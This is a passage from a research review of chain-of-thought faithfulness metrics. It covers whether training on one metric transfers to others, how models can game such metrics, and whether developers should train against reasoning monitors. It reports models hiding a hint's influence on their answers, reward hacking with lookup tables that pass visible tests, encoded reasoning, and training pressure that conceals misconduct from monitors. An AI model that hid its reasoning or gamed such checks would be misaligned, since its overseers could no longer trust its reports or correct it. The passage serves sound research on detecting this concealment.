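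Jia and colleagues found a metric that ranked two models in the wrong order. When a hint changed the models' answers, Qwen3-8B admitted the hint's influence 89% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54% of the time. But Qwen3-8B appeared to depend less on its reasoning when they measured how far the models' answers shifted without access to that reasoning. Their entropy-based and gradient-based measures ranked the models in the expected order.

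None of this shows what happens under training, because two metrics that give conflicting results on existing texts could still rise together if training changes something that affects both.

### Training on one metric and measuring the rest

Sun and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, scored them on one metric, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest. They then trained the model either by supervised fine-tuning on the highest scorer or by DPO on the pair, and measured how every metric had changed. If $f_i$ is the metric used in training and $f_j$ is any metric, the gain transfer is

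$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c),$$

where $c$ is the original model's reasoning and $c'$ is the trained model's.

The study used three open models with four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). The six metrics were the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP, and a version of the unlearning test that measures the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. CC-SHAP was used only for evaluation because it was too slow for training.

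DPO raised the score it targeted in 29 of 30 cases, and supervised fine-tuning did so in 26 of 30. The table shows how often training raised the other scores.

| Trained on | Scored on | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | The other three corruption tests | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| A corruption test | CC-SHAP | 20 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| A corruption test | Unlearning | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
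| Unlearning | The four corruption tests and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |

If the training had no systematic effect on the other scores, about half should rise by chance. On the corruption tests, 45 of 72 rose, which is not far above the 36 expected by chance, especially as the 72 results come from only 24 trained models. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the excess on OpenBookQA, with 18 rises out of 24, compared with 27 out of 48 for the other two models combined.

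Transfer between corruption tests was strongest for early answering and filler tokens, where training on one raised the score on the other in 20 of 24 cases. The two tests are similar, since early answering removes the last third of the reasoning and filler tokens replaces all of it with dots. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between tests that work differently.

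The transfer to CC-SHAP and the unlearning test is therefore more interesting, because neither alters the written reasoning. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on average, compared with 0.048 from training on unlearning directly. Training on mistake insertion raised it by only 0.010.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning test is the more reliable training target because its gains spread more consistently, but the counts support this only modestly. The 23 out of 25 figure omits one poor run, Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning on LogiQA, in which four of the five scores fell, while the counts for corruption targets include Llama's supervised runs. With the missing run included, training on the unlearning test raised 24 of 30 scores on both datasets, or 80%, while training on corruption tests raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48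 cases, or 83%. Unlearning has an advantage on some individual tests. It raised the early answering score in 11 of 12 cases, again counting the missing run, compared with 28 of 36 for training on the other corruption tests.

One proposed explanation for why the unlearning target transfers well is that about 95% of the chains it selects also count as faithful on the corruption tests. This would help explain the transfer only if the percentage is noticeably lower among the chains it doesn't select.

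The average gains across all metrics were also small, at 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for supervised fine-tuning, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ley, Tanneru and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned models on chains that scored well on early answering, and also tried using such chains as examples in the prompt. Both methods produced marginal improvements that didn't generalise across datasets. They used only early answering to measure faithfulness, so their results don't show whether gains carry over between metrics.

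### One model in detail

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA show that transfer can be uneven. Sun and colleagues trained the single-target models below with DPO, then made each merged model by adding the weight changes from two of those runs, without further training. Higher is better for the first three tests, and closer to zero is better for paraphrasing.

| Model | Early answering | Mistake insertion | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
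|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on mistake insertion | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Trained on filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Trained on paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Merged: early answering + filler tokens | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |
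| Merged: early answering + mistake insertion | 0.307 | 0.331 | 0.308 | −0.025 |
| Merged: mistake insertion + filler tokens | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.266 | −0.060 |
| Merged: early answering + paraphrasing | 0.257 | 0.187 | 0.283 | −0.032 |

Training on mistake insertion nearly doubled the score on that metric, from 0.097 to 0.191, but the early-answering score barely changed, going from 0.121 to 0.119. However, supervised fine-tuning on the same metric raised the early-answering score by 0.050, so the failure to transfer depends partly on the training method. It may also depend on chance, since the published confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions and don't cover variation between repeated training runs.

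Merging the early-answering and filler-token models raised the early-answering score to 0.376, far above either model alone. The two sets of weight changes point in fairly similar directions, so adding them probably works like training further in the same direction. If so, the merged models give some idea of what stronger optimization would do. Their scores rose steeply on the three metrics that reward a changed answer. But all 18 merged models, across three base models, scored worse on paraphrasing than their base model, even when one of the two models being merged had been trained on paraphrasing.

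### Whether training made the models fragile

A possible explanation is that the models became fragile, so that almost any disturbance to their reasoning made the original answer less likely. Fragility would raise scores on early answering, mistake insertion and filler tokens and lower them on paraphrasing. The merged models fit that pattern. So do the models trained on mistake insertion for OpenBookQA, where paraphrasing scores fell in all six, but on LogiQA they fell in only two of six.

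Sun and colleagues suggest instead that a model must be stable under rewording before it can respond properly to changes in content, and that training it to be sensitive to such changes can damage this stability. Their account fits the asymmetry in the results. Training on paraphrasing raised scores on the other corruption tests in 26 of 36 cases, while training on those tests raised the paraphrasing score in only 19 of 36. If stability and sensitivity were simply opposites, training on paraphrasing should have lowered the other scores.

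The sizes of the changes are also evidence against general fragility. Mistake insertion and paraphrasing both rewrite part of the reasoning, but only mistake insertion changes its meaning, here by swapping a word for its opposite. When Sun and colleagues merged Llama's early-answering and filler-token models, the mistake-insertion score rose by 0.13, but paraphrasing worsened by less than 0.02. The merged model had become much more sensitive to changes in meaning than to changes in wording. However, the paraphrasing average could hide some fragility, because positive and negative scores may cancel out.

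Many of the shared gains may have a simpler explanation in how the corruption scores are calculated. Each score is the fall in the answer's probability when the reasoning is corrupted. Suppose the probability is 0.6 with the reasoning intact and 0.5 after the corruption, giving a score of 0.1. If training raises the intact probability to 0.9 and leaves the other at 0.5, the score becomes 0.4. Early answering, mistake insertion and filler tokens all start from the same intact probability, so their scores would all rise together. The model has become more confident when its reasoning is intact, but that doesn't mean the reasoning reveals what caused its answer.

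Individual responses offer some evidence that improvement on one faithfulness metric carries over to others. The largest gains for Qwen2.5-7B on the four corruption tests came from 27 different questions. For 15 of these questions, the gain appeared on more than one test, often because the reasoning now agreed better with the answer.

In one question, the model had to choose which wheel would stop a car faster, and the correct answer was the one with dry brake pads. Before training, the model reasoned that dry pads were best but chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but its reasoning now included the claim that water increases friction because it "acts as a bonding agent". The early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 and the filler-token score from 0.21 to 0.65. The answer now depends on the written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't explain why the model chose wet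 pads before training.

Another example looks more like gaming of the early-answering metric. The model was asked how we can see that fur colour is inherited, and its reasoning originally began with the statement that parents pass it on. After training, it went through the options one by one before choosing kittens that look like their parents, and its early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less post-hoc reasoning, but the model may only have delayed the decisive step. Only two questions improved on early answering alone. Both improved in this way, and neither had a known cause to check against.

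Eight questions improved only on mistake insertion. In these, the reasoning mostly became shorter, from an average of 899 characters to 730, as the model dropped redundant explanation. That redundancy may have helped the original model recover from an altered word. Removing it could make the answer more sensitive to mistakes without making the reasoning more faithful.

### Flaws that several metrics can share

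Metrics can also rise together because they all respond to whether the answer is correct. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared metrics with human labels of which chains were unfaithful. Marking a chain as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong matched the human labels at least as well as any purpose-built metric did, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance. People may be more likely to call reasoning unfaithful when it leads to a wrong answer, so the labels are not ground truth. But if metrics partly track correctness, training that improves accuracy could raise several of them at once.

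In FaithMATE, every trained model became more accurate on OpenBookQA, with average gains of 7.8 percentage points from supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 from DPO. On LogiQA, accuracy barely changed on average, yet training on one corruption test still raised scores on another in 51 of 72 cases, so higher accuracy can't explain all of the transfer.

A planted hint could expose a more serious flaw that the metrics share. Reasoning that argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint, like GPT-3.5's oil-spill argument, can score well on the three tests that reward a changed answer. It also scores well on the paraphrasing test if rewording it leaves the answer unchanged. Its CC-SHAP score may be high too, because the hint influences both the argument and the answer. Training could therefore raise all five scores even if the reasoning still never mentioned the hint.

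FaithMATE neither demonstrates gaming nor rules it out, because Sun and colleagues didn't plant any causes. They left out bias-mention tests because the results depend heavily on what researchers count as a mention. A real improvement could also be mistaken for gaming, since it might not transfer to metrics that measure different aspects of faithfulness.

The training method also gave the models little opportunity to learn new ways to game the metrics. Sun and colleagues chose all the training examples from text the untrained model had written. They didn't use GRPO, which scores new responses throughout training, because most of the metrics were too slow to compute. The unlearning test alone took about 20 minutes per example. A model trained on new responses might learn tricks that rarely or never appeared in the original 40 samples. The results cover only multiple-choice questions, where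 it is easy to tell whether an answer has changed.

Jia and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, or for code that passed its tests, and changed how the reward updated the model. The reward included no faithfulness metric. One version stopped the update from directly strengthening the answer's attention to the prompt. Scores on their faithfulness metrics improved, and the models disclosed shortcuts and reward hacking more openly in their reasoning. Some of the improvement in the scores is unsurprising, because the method suppresses the prompt's direct influence on the answer, which the metrics measure. The more open reasoning is better evidence of a real gain, because neither the reward nor the changed update targeted disclosure of shortcuts.

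## Held-out measures that could reveal a gamed metric

Several faithfulness metrics can rise together even if the reasoning reveals nothing new, so scoring a trained model on whichever other metrics are available isn't enough. A useful held-out measure rests on a different assumption from the training target. Corruption tests that score a changed answer as faithful all rest on the assumption that reasoning is faithful when the answer depends on it, and they all miss a hint that influences the answer through the reasoning.

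The measure also shouldn't share a scoring artefact with the target that can move both numbers at once. Early answering and filler tokens share one, because a model that becomes more confident with its reasoning intact scores higher on both. Finally, researchers must not have used the measure to train the model, choose between checkpoints or set a parameter. Hase and Potts chose a weight in their loss because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, so that result is weak evidence about their method.

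### Removing or changing the cause

The most direct check is to delete the suspected cause from the prompt and ask the question again. If the answer changes and the original reasoning never mentioned the cause, that reasoning is unfaithful, regardless of the score on the trained metric. The check doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded or when the answer appears in it, so it can expose gaming of both corruption tests and bias-mention rates.

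Deletion tests need a control because models that sample their answers sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gives a different answer on 10% of repeated runs, deleting a cue that has no influence will also appear to change about 10% of its answers. Researchers can measure this chance variation by asking again with the cue still in place. A more serious limit is that they can only delete a cause they already suspect.

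*Position* (2026) describes a version that starts from the factors the reasoning presents as decisive. Researchers change those factors in a new prompt and check whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. Suppose a model writes that it rejected a job applicant for lack of experience. If it also rejects the same applicant with ten more years of experience, the stated reason was probably not decisive. This test can expose false reasons that nobody planted, but it can't find a cause that the reasoning left out. *Position* also proposes training on such checks, but they would then no longer be held out.

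Testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of cues can show whether it has only learned a stock admission. Whether a cue points toward or away from an option matters as well as its wording, since Hase and Potts found little improvement on cues that mark an option as wrong. Poor results don't prove gaming, though, because the model may have gained a real but narrow ability.

To measure false admissions, researchers need cases where the answer matches the cue and stays the same when they delete the cue. Such cases can be scarce, and a small sample leaves the rate uncertain. If a model makes no false admissions in 30 cases, its true rate could still be about 10%. Prompts with no cue are easier to collect but less informative, because a model that claims to have used any cue-like text it sees would make no false admissions on them.

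### Models with a known fault

Researchers can also build a fault into a model so that they know what a good measure should find. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) did this with Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from each of three puzzle tasks, such as counting the business days between two dates. They chose tasks that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% with it.

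| Fault | How they built it in | Test that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | The prompt gives the answer, and the model learns to write the usual reasoning anyway | Removing the reasoning |
| Encoded reasoning | A fixed code replaces numbers and key words in the reasoning | Paraphrasing the reasoning |
| Internalised reasoning | The model writes reasoning for an unrelated task, then the correct answer | Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant reasoning |

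Each test compares the probability of the answer after the original reasoning, $p$, with its probability after the alteration, $q$. For removal and replacement, the score is

$$\frac{\log p - \log q}{-(\log p + \log q)},$$

which is zero if the alteration makes no difference and approaches 1 as $q$ falls towards zero. The paraphrasing score has the opposite sign, so a clearly negative value suggests that the wording carries hidden information. All three tests picked out the fault they were designed for as fine-tuning progressed, although the paraphrasing signal faded late in training on one task.

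Some of this success is due to the set-up. The replacement test inserts reasoning from an unrelated task. The third model had learned to write this kind of text, so it is unfamiliar only to the other models. The removal test left the answer in the post-hoc model's prompt, so that model could answer without using its reasoning, but it didn't necessarily do so.

The formula also exaggerates small changes when a model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 99.9% to 99%, the score is 0.82. Training that only makes a model more confident could therefore raise the score a lot. The same artefact affects several corruption tests.

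Other studies where the cause of a model's answer is known show how little a transcript can reveal. In the synthetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, a model trained only on error-free chains can compute its answer from the original question, the intermediate step, or a mixture of the two. Its text is perfectly consistent in every case, and only editing the step shows which it uses. Zaman and Srivastava, who edited models to hold known false beliefs, found that no metric was significantly better than chance on questions that require several facts.

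These studies use models whose answers have known causes to check metrics or to learn how unfaithful reasoning arises. None of them trained such a model on a faithfulness metric, which would be the cleanest test for gaming. Researchers could teach a model to follow a hidden pattern, confirm the pattern's influence by deleting it, and then train the model to score well on early answering. If the score rose while the pattern still determined the answers and the reasoning never mentioned it, the metric would have improved without the reasoning becoming more faithful. The result might not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training, because deliberately installed faults may be unusually simple.

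### Confidence that arrives early

A model that takes a shortcut may settle on its answer well before its reasoning reaches that answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this sign using three kinds of shortcut. In the maths version, some prompts attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. In others, the correct answer matched the question number, and the researchers trained models until they exploited the pattern. The third shortcut was a training reward that accepted any number divisible by 5. For the first two, the researchers counted a response as a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint and wrongly without it.

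Their measure forces the model to answer after each step of its reasoning and records how concentrated its probabilities are. High confidence early on suggests a shortcut. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems, it was 0.78 with the professor's hint and 0.87 with the numbered questions. On code problems, it was 0.64 with the professor's hint and 0.77 when the prompt began with the solution.

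The score doesn't depend on what the reasoning admits, so it could be informative about a model that researchers have trained to mention hints. It is a weak check on early answering because both procedures interrupt the reasoning and force an answer, so a model that learned to delay its decisive step would improve on both. A model may also be confident early because the question is easy, and still explain its answer accurately.

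### Altered reasoning and the position that follows

*RFEval* starts a model's reasoning with a flawed argument and lets the model continue. Another language model then identifies the position taken in the reasoning, in any explanation that follows and in the final answer. To count as faithful, an output must meet three conditions, the first being that the position stays consistent throughout the model's ordinary output. The position must also stay consistent after the insertion, unless the model identifies the flaw that led it to change course. Finally, the insertion must change the position of either the reasoning or the answer.

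Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs failed, mostly because the model became inconsistent after the insertion. In some cases the reasoning still supported the flawed conclusion, but the model gave a different answer without acknowledging the change. Scores were also lower in models trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, falling from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning left the first family's score almost unchanged from the base model's 59%, so it doesn't always lower scores.

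If a model is trained with mistake insertion, *RFEval* could detect whether it abandons its answer after any disturbance without explaining why. But under the published formula, a model fails the third condition if it points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, and it can pass all three if it follows the flaw to a wrong answer. Mistake insertion has the same bias, so the consistency scores are a more useful check than the combined score.

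The benchmark also leaves out cases where the inserted argument agrees with the model's own position, which make up about 27% of cases on average and more than half of those about reviewing papers. Training can change which questions qualify, so researchers should compare the same questions before and after training. A model that argues coherently for a hinted answer could also pass without mentioning the hint.

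### Unlearning a reasoning step

Altering the text of a step doesn't stop a model from recalling the same information on its own. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the information from the model itself:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with and without reasoning. The test continues only if the two answers agree.
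2. Researchers split the reasoning into sentences. For each one, they take a fresh copy of the model and adjust its weights to make the sentence's content words less likely.
3. Each altered copy answers the question without reasoning. If any copy gives a new answer, the reasoning counts as faithful.

Tutek and colleagues checked that the unlearning was reasonably precise. On average, it left at least 94.8% of answers to other questions from the same dataset unchanged, and it barely affected accuracy on MMLU. Unlearning changed the answer more often than mistake insertion did in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on elementary science questions, unlearning changed 44% of answers and mistake insertion changed 18%. When unlearning did change the answer, the altered model's new reasoning usually supported a different option too.

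This test could expose a model that has learned to follow whatever argument it writes. Such a model would do well on mistake insertion, but unlearning the argument should barely change its answer if the argument plays no part in how it normally answers. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the unlearning may not have worked or the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore regard their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness.

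That bound holds only if answers change because the model relied on the unlearned sentences. In one of the paper's examples, unlearning the sentence that states the answer made the answer less likely, which would probably happen however the model had chosen it. Longer reasoning is also more likely to pass by accident, because it has more sentences whose unlearning could change the answer. If each unlearning changed the answer by accident 2% of the time, reasoning with 5 sentences would pass by accident about 10% of the time, and reasoning with 15 about 26%.

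Training can also change which questions the unlearning test covers. The test excludes every question where the model's answers with and without reasoning disagree, and training on corruption tests tends to make them disagree. The test also does not detect whether the reasoning leaves out a hint. When Zaman and Srivastava applied it to prompts with hints, they kept the hint in the prompt throughout. A changed answer showed that the information in a step mattered, but not that the reasoning contained the reason the model favoured that answer.

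### Measuring the flow of information

Jia and colleagues estimate how much an answer depends on the prompt and how much on the reasoning. For each token $t$, they compute $g_t$, the size of the gradient of the model's loss on its answer with respect to that token's embedding. This measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the token. Adding up $g_t$ over the prompt, the reasoning and the answer gives three totals, $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$. The prompt's share and the reasoning's share are

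$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

Their second approach blocks the answer's attention to either the prompt or the reasoning and measures how far the model's distribution over answers moves:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\bigr), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\bigr).$$

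Faithful reasoning should score low on the two DE measures, which track the prompt's direct influence on the answer, and high on the two Nec measures, which track how much the answer depends on the reasoning. If a model had learned to write admissions that play no part in its answer, the prompt's direct influence should stay high. The measures would still miss a last line of reasoning written to fit a hint.

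Jia and colleagues validated the measures by comparing Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model's in 54.3%. Both gradient shares ranked the models in the same order as the judges, but KL-Nec ranked them in reverse. KL-DE became unstable when a model was nearly certain of its answer.

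Comparing two models is a weak test, since a measure unrelated to disclosure would have an even chance of ordering them correctly. The two gradient shares also add up to 1 minus the answer's own share, so their agreement is nearly a single result rather than two. Both shares also depend on length. Ignoring the answer's tokens, if every token had the same gradient, a 100-token prompt would have a share of about 33% with a 200-token chain of thought and 10% with a 900-token one. Training that lengthens the reasoning could therefore improve both shares while the answer's cause stays hidden.

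Jia and colleagues also tried four changes to the GRPO update that left the reward unchanged. Two block the direct connection from prompt to answer, one throughout the update calculation and the other only in the learning signal that passes back through the model. The third lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight changes, and the fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. On arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, all four made the hinted value appear more often in the reasoning. In code repair, models still passed the visible tests with lookup tables, but every change except blocking the connection only in the learning signal made those tables appear far more often in the reasoning. Jia and colleagues also used the third change to train a model on maths without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them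 about as often as a model with standard training, but its reasoning continued to acknowledge them, while the standard model's reasoning became less open about them.

The arithmetic result is weaker evidence of disclosure than it sounds, because any reasoning that contains the hinted value counts as a mention. A model that follows a hint to 42 and writes "so the answer is 42" would count, even if it never acknowledged the hint. The maths experiment is more convincing because it included a separate count of explicit acknowledgements, which also held steady.

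### Filtering training with a frozen probe

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) use a probe as part of the training reward to reduce what they call reasoning theater, where a model keeps writing after it could give the correct answer. To label the steps, they stop a base model's reasoning after each one and force it to answer. The first step after which the model answers correctly is the commitment point, and every later step counts as theater. They train the probe to predict these labels from the base model's activations, then freeze it.

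During GRPO, a separate frozen copy of the base model reads each response that the model in training has written. The probe estimates the probability that each step is theater. If $\bar{p}$ is the average, $r$ the reward for a correct answer and $\tau$ a threshold, the filtered reward is

$$\tilde r = \mathbb{1}[\bar p < \tau]\, r.$$

The filter gives no reward to a correct answer with too much apparent theater. With it, the share of responses the probe flagged on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, or from about 35 to 10 out of 131. A length penalty raised the share to 37.4%, so the filter did more than favour short responses. The reported reductions of 100% on school arithmetic and 50% on exam questions amounted to only three and four responses out of 500.

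The model might have learned to evade the probe. To check, Parekh and Goyal used forced answering to relabel LiveCodeBench responses as theatrical or faithful, then measured how well the original probe separated the two. Its AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training, which they present as a sign that the model had really reduced theater.

This is reasonable evidence that the probe still predicts its labels. But the probe runs on a frozen copy of the base model, so training could affect its output only by changing the text the model writes, and some changes to the text would make both the probe and the labels wrong. If the model left the decisive step until the end, forced answering would show no early commitment, and the probe might well give the same result. In that case the AUROC would stay high even though the model had settled on its answer long before.

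The labels also miss two cases. A response that never yields the correct answer counts as having no theater, so a model that follows a misleading hint from the start can avoid the theater label however long it spends justifying the wrong answer. A one-step response has nothing after the commitment point, so a model could copy an answer from the prompt, write one line and get a perfect score.

The perfect AUROC is surprising because the probe scored 0.928 on held-out programming data when it was first trained. Only about 33% of the original responses in the top third by theater score were correct. Forced answering would classify most of the incorrect ones as uncommitted, unless they had produced working code at an earlier step. That is hard to reconcile with perfect separation, although the audit may have covered clearer cases.

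Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that using the same probe for training and evaluation is circular, so they also used language models as judges without showing them the probe's scores. On LiveCodeBench, a judge rated 49% of responses faithful after standard training and 73% after filtered training. In direct comparisons, however, a judge rated the standard model's response more padded in only 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs, compared with 71% of arithmetic pairs, where the probe had flagged almost nothing. The ratings support the claim that the filter reduces padding, but they are based only on the text and don't show what caused the answer. Parekh and Goyal note a similar limit of forced answering, which doesn't show whether the visible reasoning caused the answer.

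### Matching the measure to the target

For each target, the table lists the pattern that would suggest gaming. The last column shows whether anyone has made the comparison on a model trained on that metric.

| Trained metric | Suspected gaming | Most informative held-out measure | Expected pattern if gamed | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The model delays the decisive line and writes it to fit a hint | Deleting a planted hint | Deletion still changes the answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint | No |
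| Mistake insertion | The model abandons its answer after any disturbance | Harmless rewording, plus *RFEval*'s consistency scores | Rewording changes the answer, or the model switches without explanation | Partly: Sun and colleagues and Akter and colleagues tested rewording |
| Dependence on completed reasoning | The model needs a block of text but not its content | Filler of the same length, compared with shortened reasoning | The reward rises, but the effect of content doesn't | Partly: Mendi and Bent found no improvement in the effect of content, but did not report the rate they rewarded |
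| Bias-mention rate | The model writes a stock admission | False admissions among answers that match the cue | Admissions are as common when the cue made no difference | Partly: Turpin and colleagues measured false admissions, but not separately for these answers |
| Predictability from the reasoning (Hase and Potts) | The model learns a list of cues to discuss | Cues in a new direction, and causes outside the prompt | The gain disappears with unfamiliar causes | Partly: new directions but not causes outside the prompt |
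| Unlearning | The model writes more steps, or a sentence that states the answer | Deleting a planted hint, with the number of steps held fixed | The score rises, but the hint still determines the answer and goes unmentioned | No |
| Probe score for theater | The model delays the answer, or justifies a wrong one from the start | Deleting a planted hint that points to a wrong answer | The probe score is low, but deletion still changes the answer | No |

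## Arguments for and against putting faithfulness metrics in the training objective

Held-out measures can show whether a trained metric still means anything, but developers first have to decide whether to train on it at all. The case against rests on four premises:

- Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so training has to use a proxy.
- Training selects for whatever raises the proxy.
- A model can raise the proxy without revealing what caused its answers, and this may be easier to learn than faithful reasoning.
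- After training on a metric, a good score on it is weak evidence.

If all of them hold, training could leave the reasoning no more faithful than before and give developers one fewer way to check whether it is faithful.

### Whether faithfulness can be observed

Planted hints are a partial exception, because researchers know the cause and can reward the model for disclosing it. But people read a model's reasoning largely to find causes they hadn't thought of, so the value of this training depends largely on how well it generalises from known causes to unknown ones.

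A claim that a model's reasoning is faithful in general also requires more than one metric, because reasoning can be unfaithful in unrelated ways. A model can leave out what swayed it, do useful work in parallel that it never writes down, or encode information in its choice of words. Training for brevity could, hypothetically, improve the score on one metric and worsen it on another. When Yanda Chen and colleagues counted mentions of hints, the unfaithful reasoning was longer, so training for brevity might improve the score on that metric. But the model could also learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, which would worsen its score on a metric for hidden meaning.

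### Whether selecting for a proxy does harm

Training on a faithfulness metric can improve faithfulness even though it selects for a proxy. In the earlier calculation, where the metric's correlation with faithfulness was only 0.3, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 chains raised true faithfulness by about half a standard deviation.

The forum essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) includes a broader objection from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. He argues that all training optimizes some stand-in for good behaviour, such as a judge's rating of the response. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for a model's internals, and thinks the choice depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

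The harm may depend on what else the training rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues, cited in the essay, split the reward into one term for the output and one for the reasoning. They predict that monitorability will improve if the two terms are aligned, stay the same if they are unrelated, and fall if they conflict. In their experiments, conflicting rewards reduced monitorability and were difficult to optimize. By this account, rewarding a model for admitting a hint's influence is fairly safe alongside a reward for correct answers, since the admission doesn't reduce that reward. It is riskier if another part of the reward penalizes the model for using the hint, because the same admission can then be both rewarded and punished.

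### Whether hollow solutions are easier to learn

A model can score well on an explanation metric without explaining itself faithfully, as Hsia and colleagues showed by building such a solution by hand for an older metric. Training might find similar solutions because they are easier for the model than accurate reporting. The model can repeat the same stock admission that it used a hint, whereas an accurate report requires it to distinguish the hints that changed its answer from those that didn't.

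No published training run appears to have shown a faithfulness metric rising while a known cause of the answers stayed hidden. This is limited reassurance, because most of the runs that trained on corruption tests planted no cause, so they had no known cause to check for. Related research also gives a reason for caution, since strong training pressure on the reasoning that monitors read can hide a model's misconduct without ending it.

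The closest case involves ordinary reward models. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. In a second task, they asked it to choose a pronoun to complete a sentence that mentioned a profession, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. On the maths task, the reward model they examined gave higher scores to correct answers but lower scores to responses that admitted to using the solutions, so a model could score best by using the solutions without saying so.

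On the pronoun task, the model gave the stereotypical answer more often when the sentence named a profession than when it used the word "person". Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised this difference from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. On the maths task, the same selection raised accuracy with the solution from 75% to 94% and cut admissions from 2.7% to 1.7%. But accuracy without the solution rose even more, so this doesn't show heavier reliance on the book.

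A reward based only on the text can therefore favour reasoning that hides a cause. This experiment doesn't show whether a metric designed to measure faithfulness would do the same.

### Whether a trained metric still counts as evidence

Matt MacDermott, whose argument the forum essay summarises, uses invented numbers to show what developers lose by training on a test. Suppose 10% of the training methods they might try produce a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. If they add the test to the training objective and models can easily get around it, nearly every model passes and the chance that a given one is good stays at 10%. If they keep the test out of training and discard every model that fails, 9 good models and 9 bad ones out of 100 pass, so a surviving model has a 50% chance of being good.

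Only 18% of models pass, so developers would need five or six attempts on average. Reserving several tests can help. With the same numbers, a second test of equal quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if its errors were unrelated to the first test's, but would leave it at 50% if it made exactly the same mistakes.

However, training on one measure does not necessarily ruin every similar one. Nanda suggests developers who train against a frozen probe could probably fit a new probe afterwards and still learn something from it. He is more worried about updating the probe throughout training, which would probably work better as a training method but might leave nothing for later probes to detect.

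In a reply to Nanda that the essay also quotes, Bronson Schoen argues that the crucial issue is whether a held-out detector remains. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and if they train on its reasoning, they can still check its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing left to check with. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it causes concealment, which he calls an "inverted burden of proof". Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may still work when another fails.

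In the comments on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, one commenter calls a held-out measure a standard requirement throughout machine learning and says that giving it up would be an emergency step. The essay's author agrees that held-out signals are valuable, but might accept ones more closely related to the training signal if that allowed much better training. The author draws an analogy with parents, who don't usually avoid teaching a child good behaviour just to have something left to test, but concedes that the analogy is imperfect.

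The argument for keeping some measures out of training is unusually strong for faithfulness because so few good ones exist. The most direct measure is to delete a planted cause, and developers could still train on some kinds of cause while keeping others for evaluation.

### Losing a held-out measure by accident

Reserving a measure works only if nobody trains on it by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws on Anthropic's own disclosures to describe three cases in which the company made this mistake with a model's reasoning.

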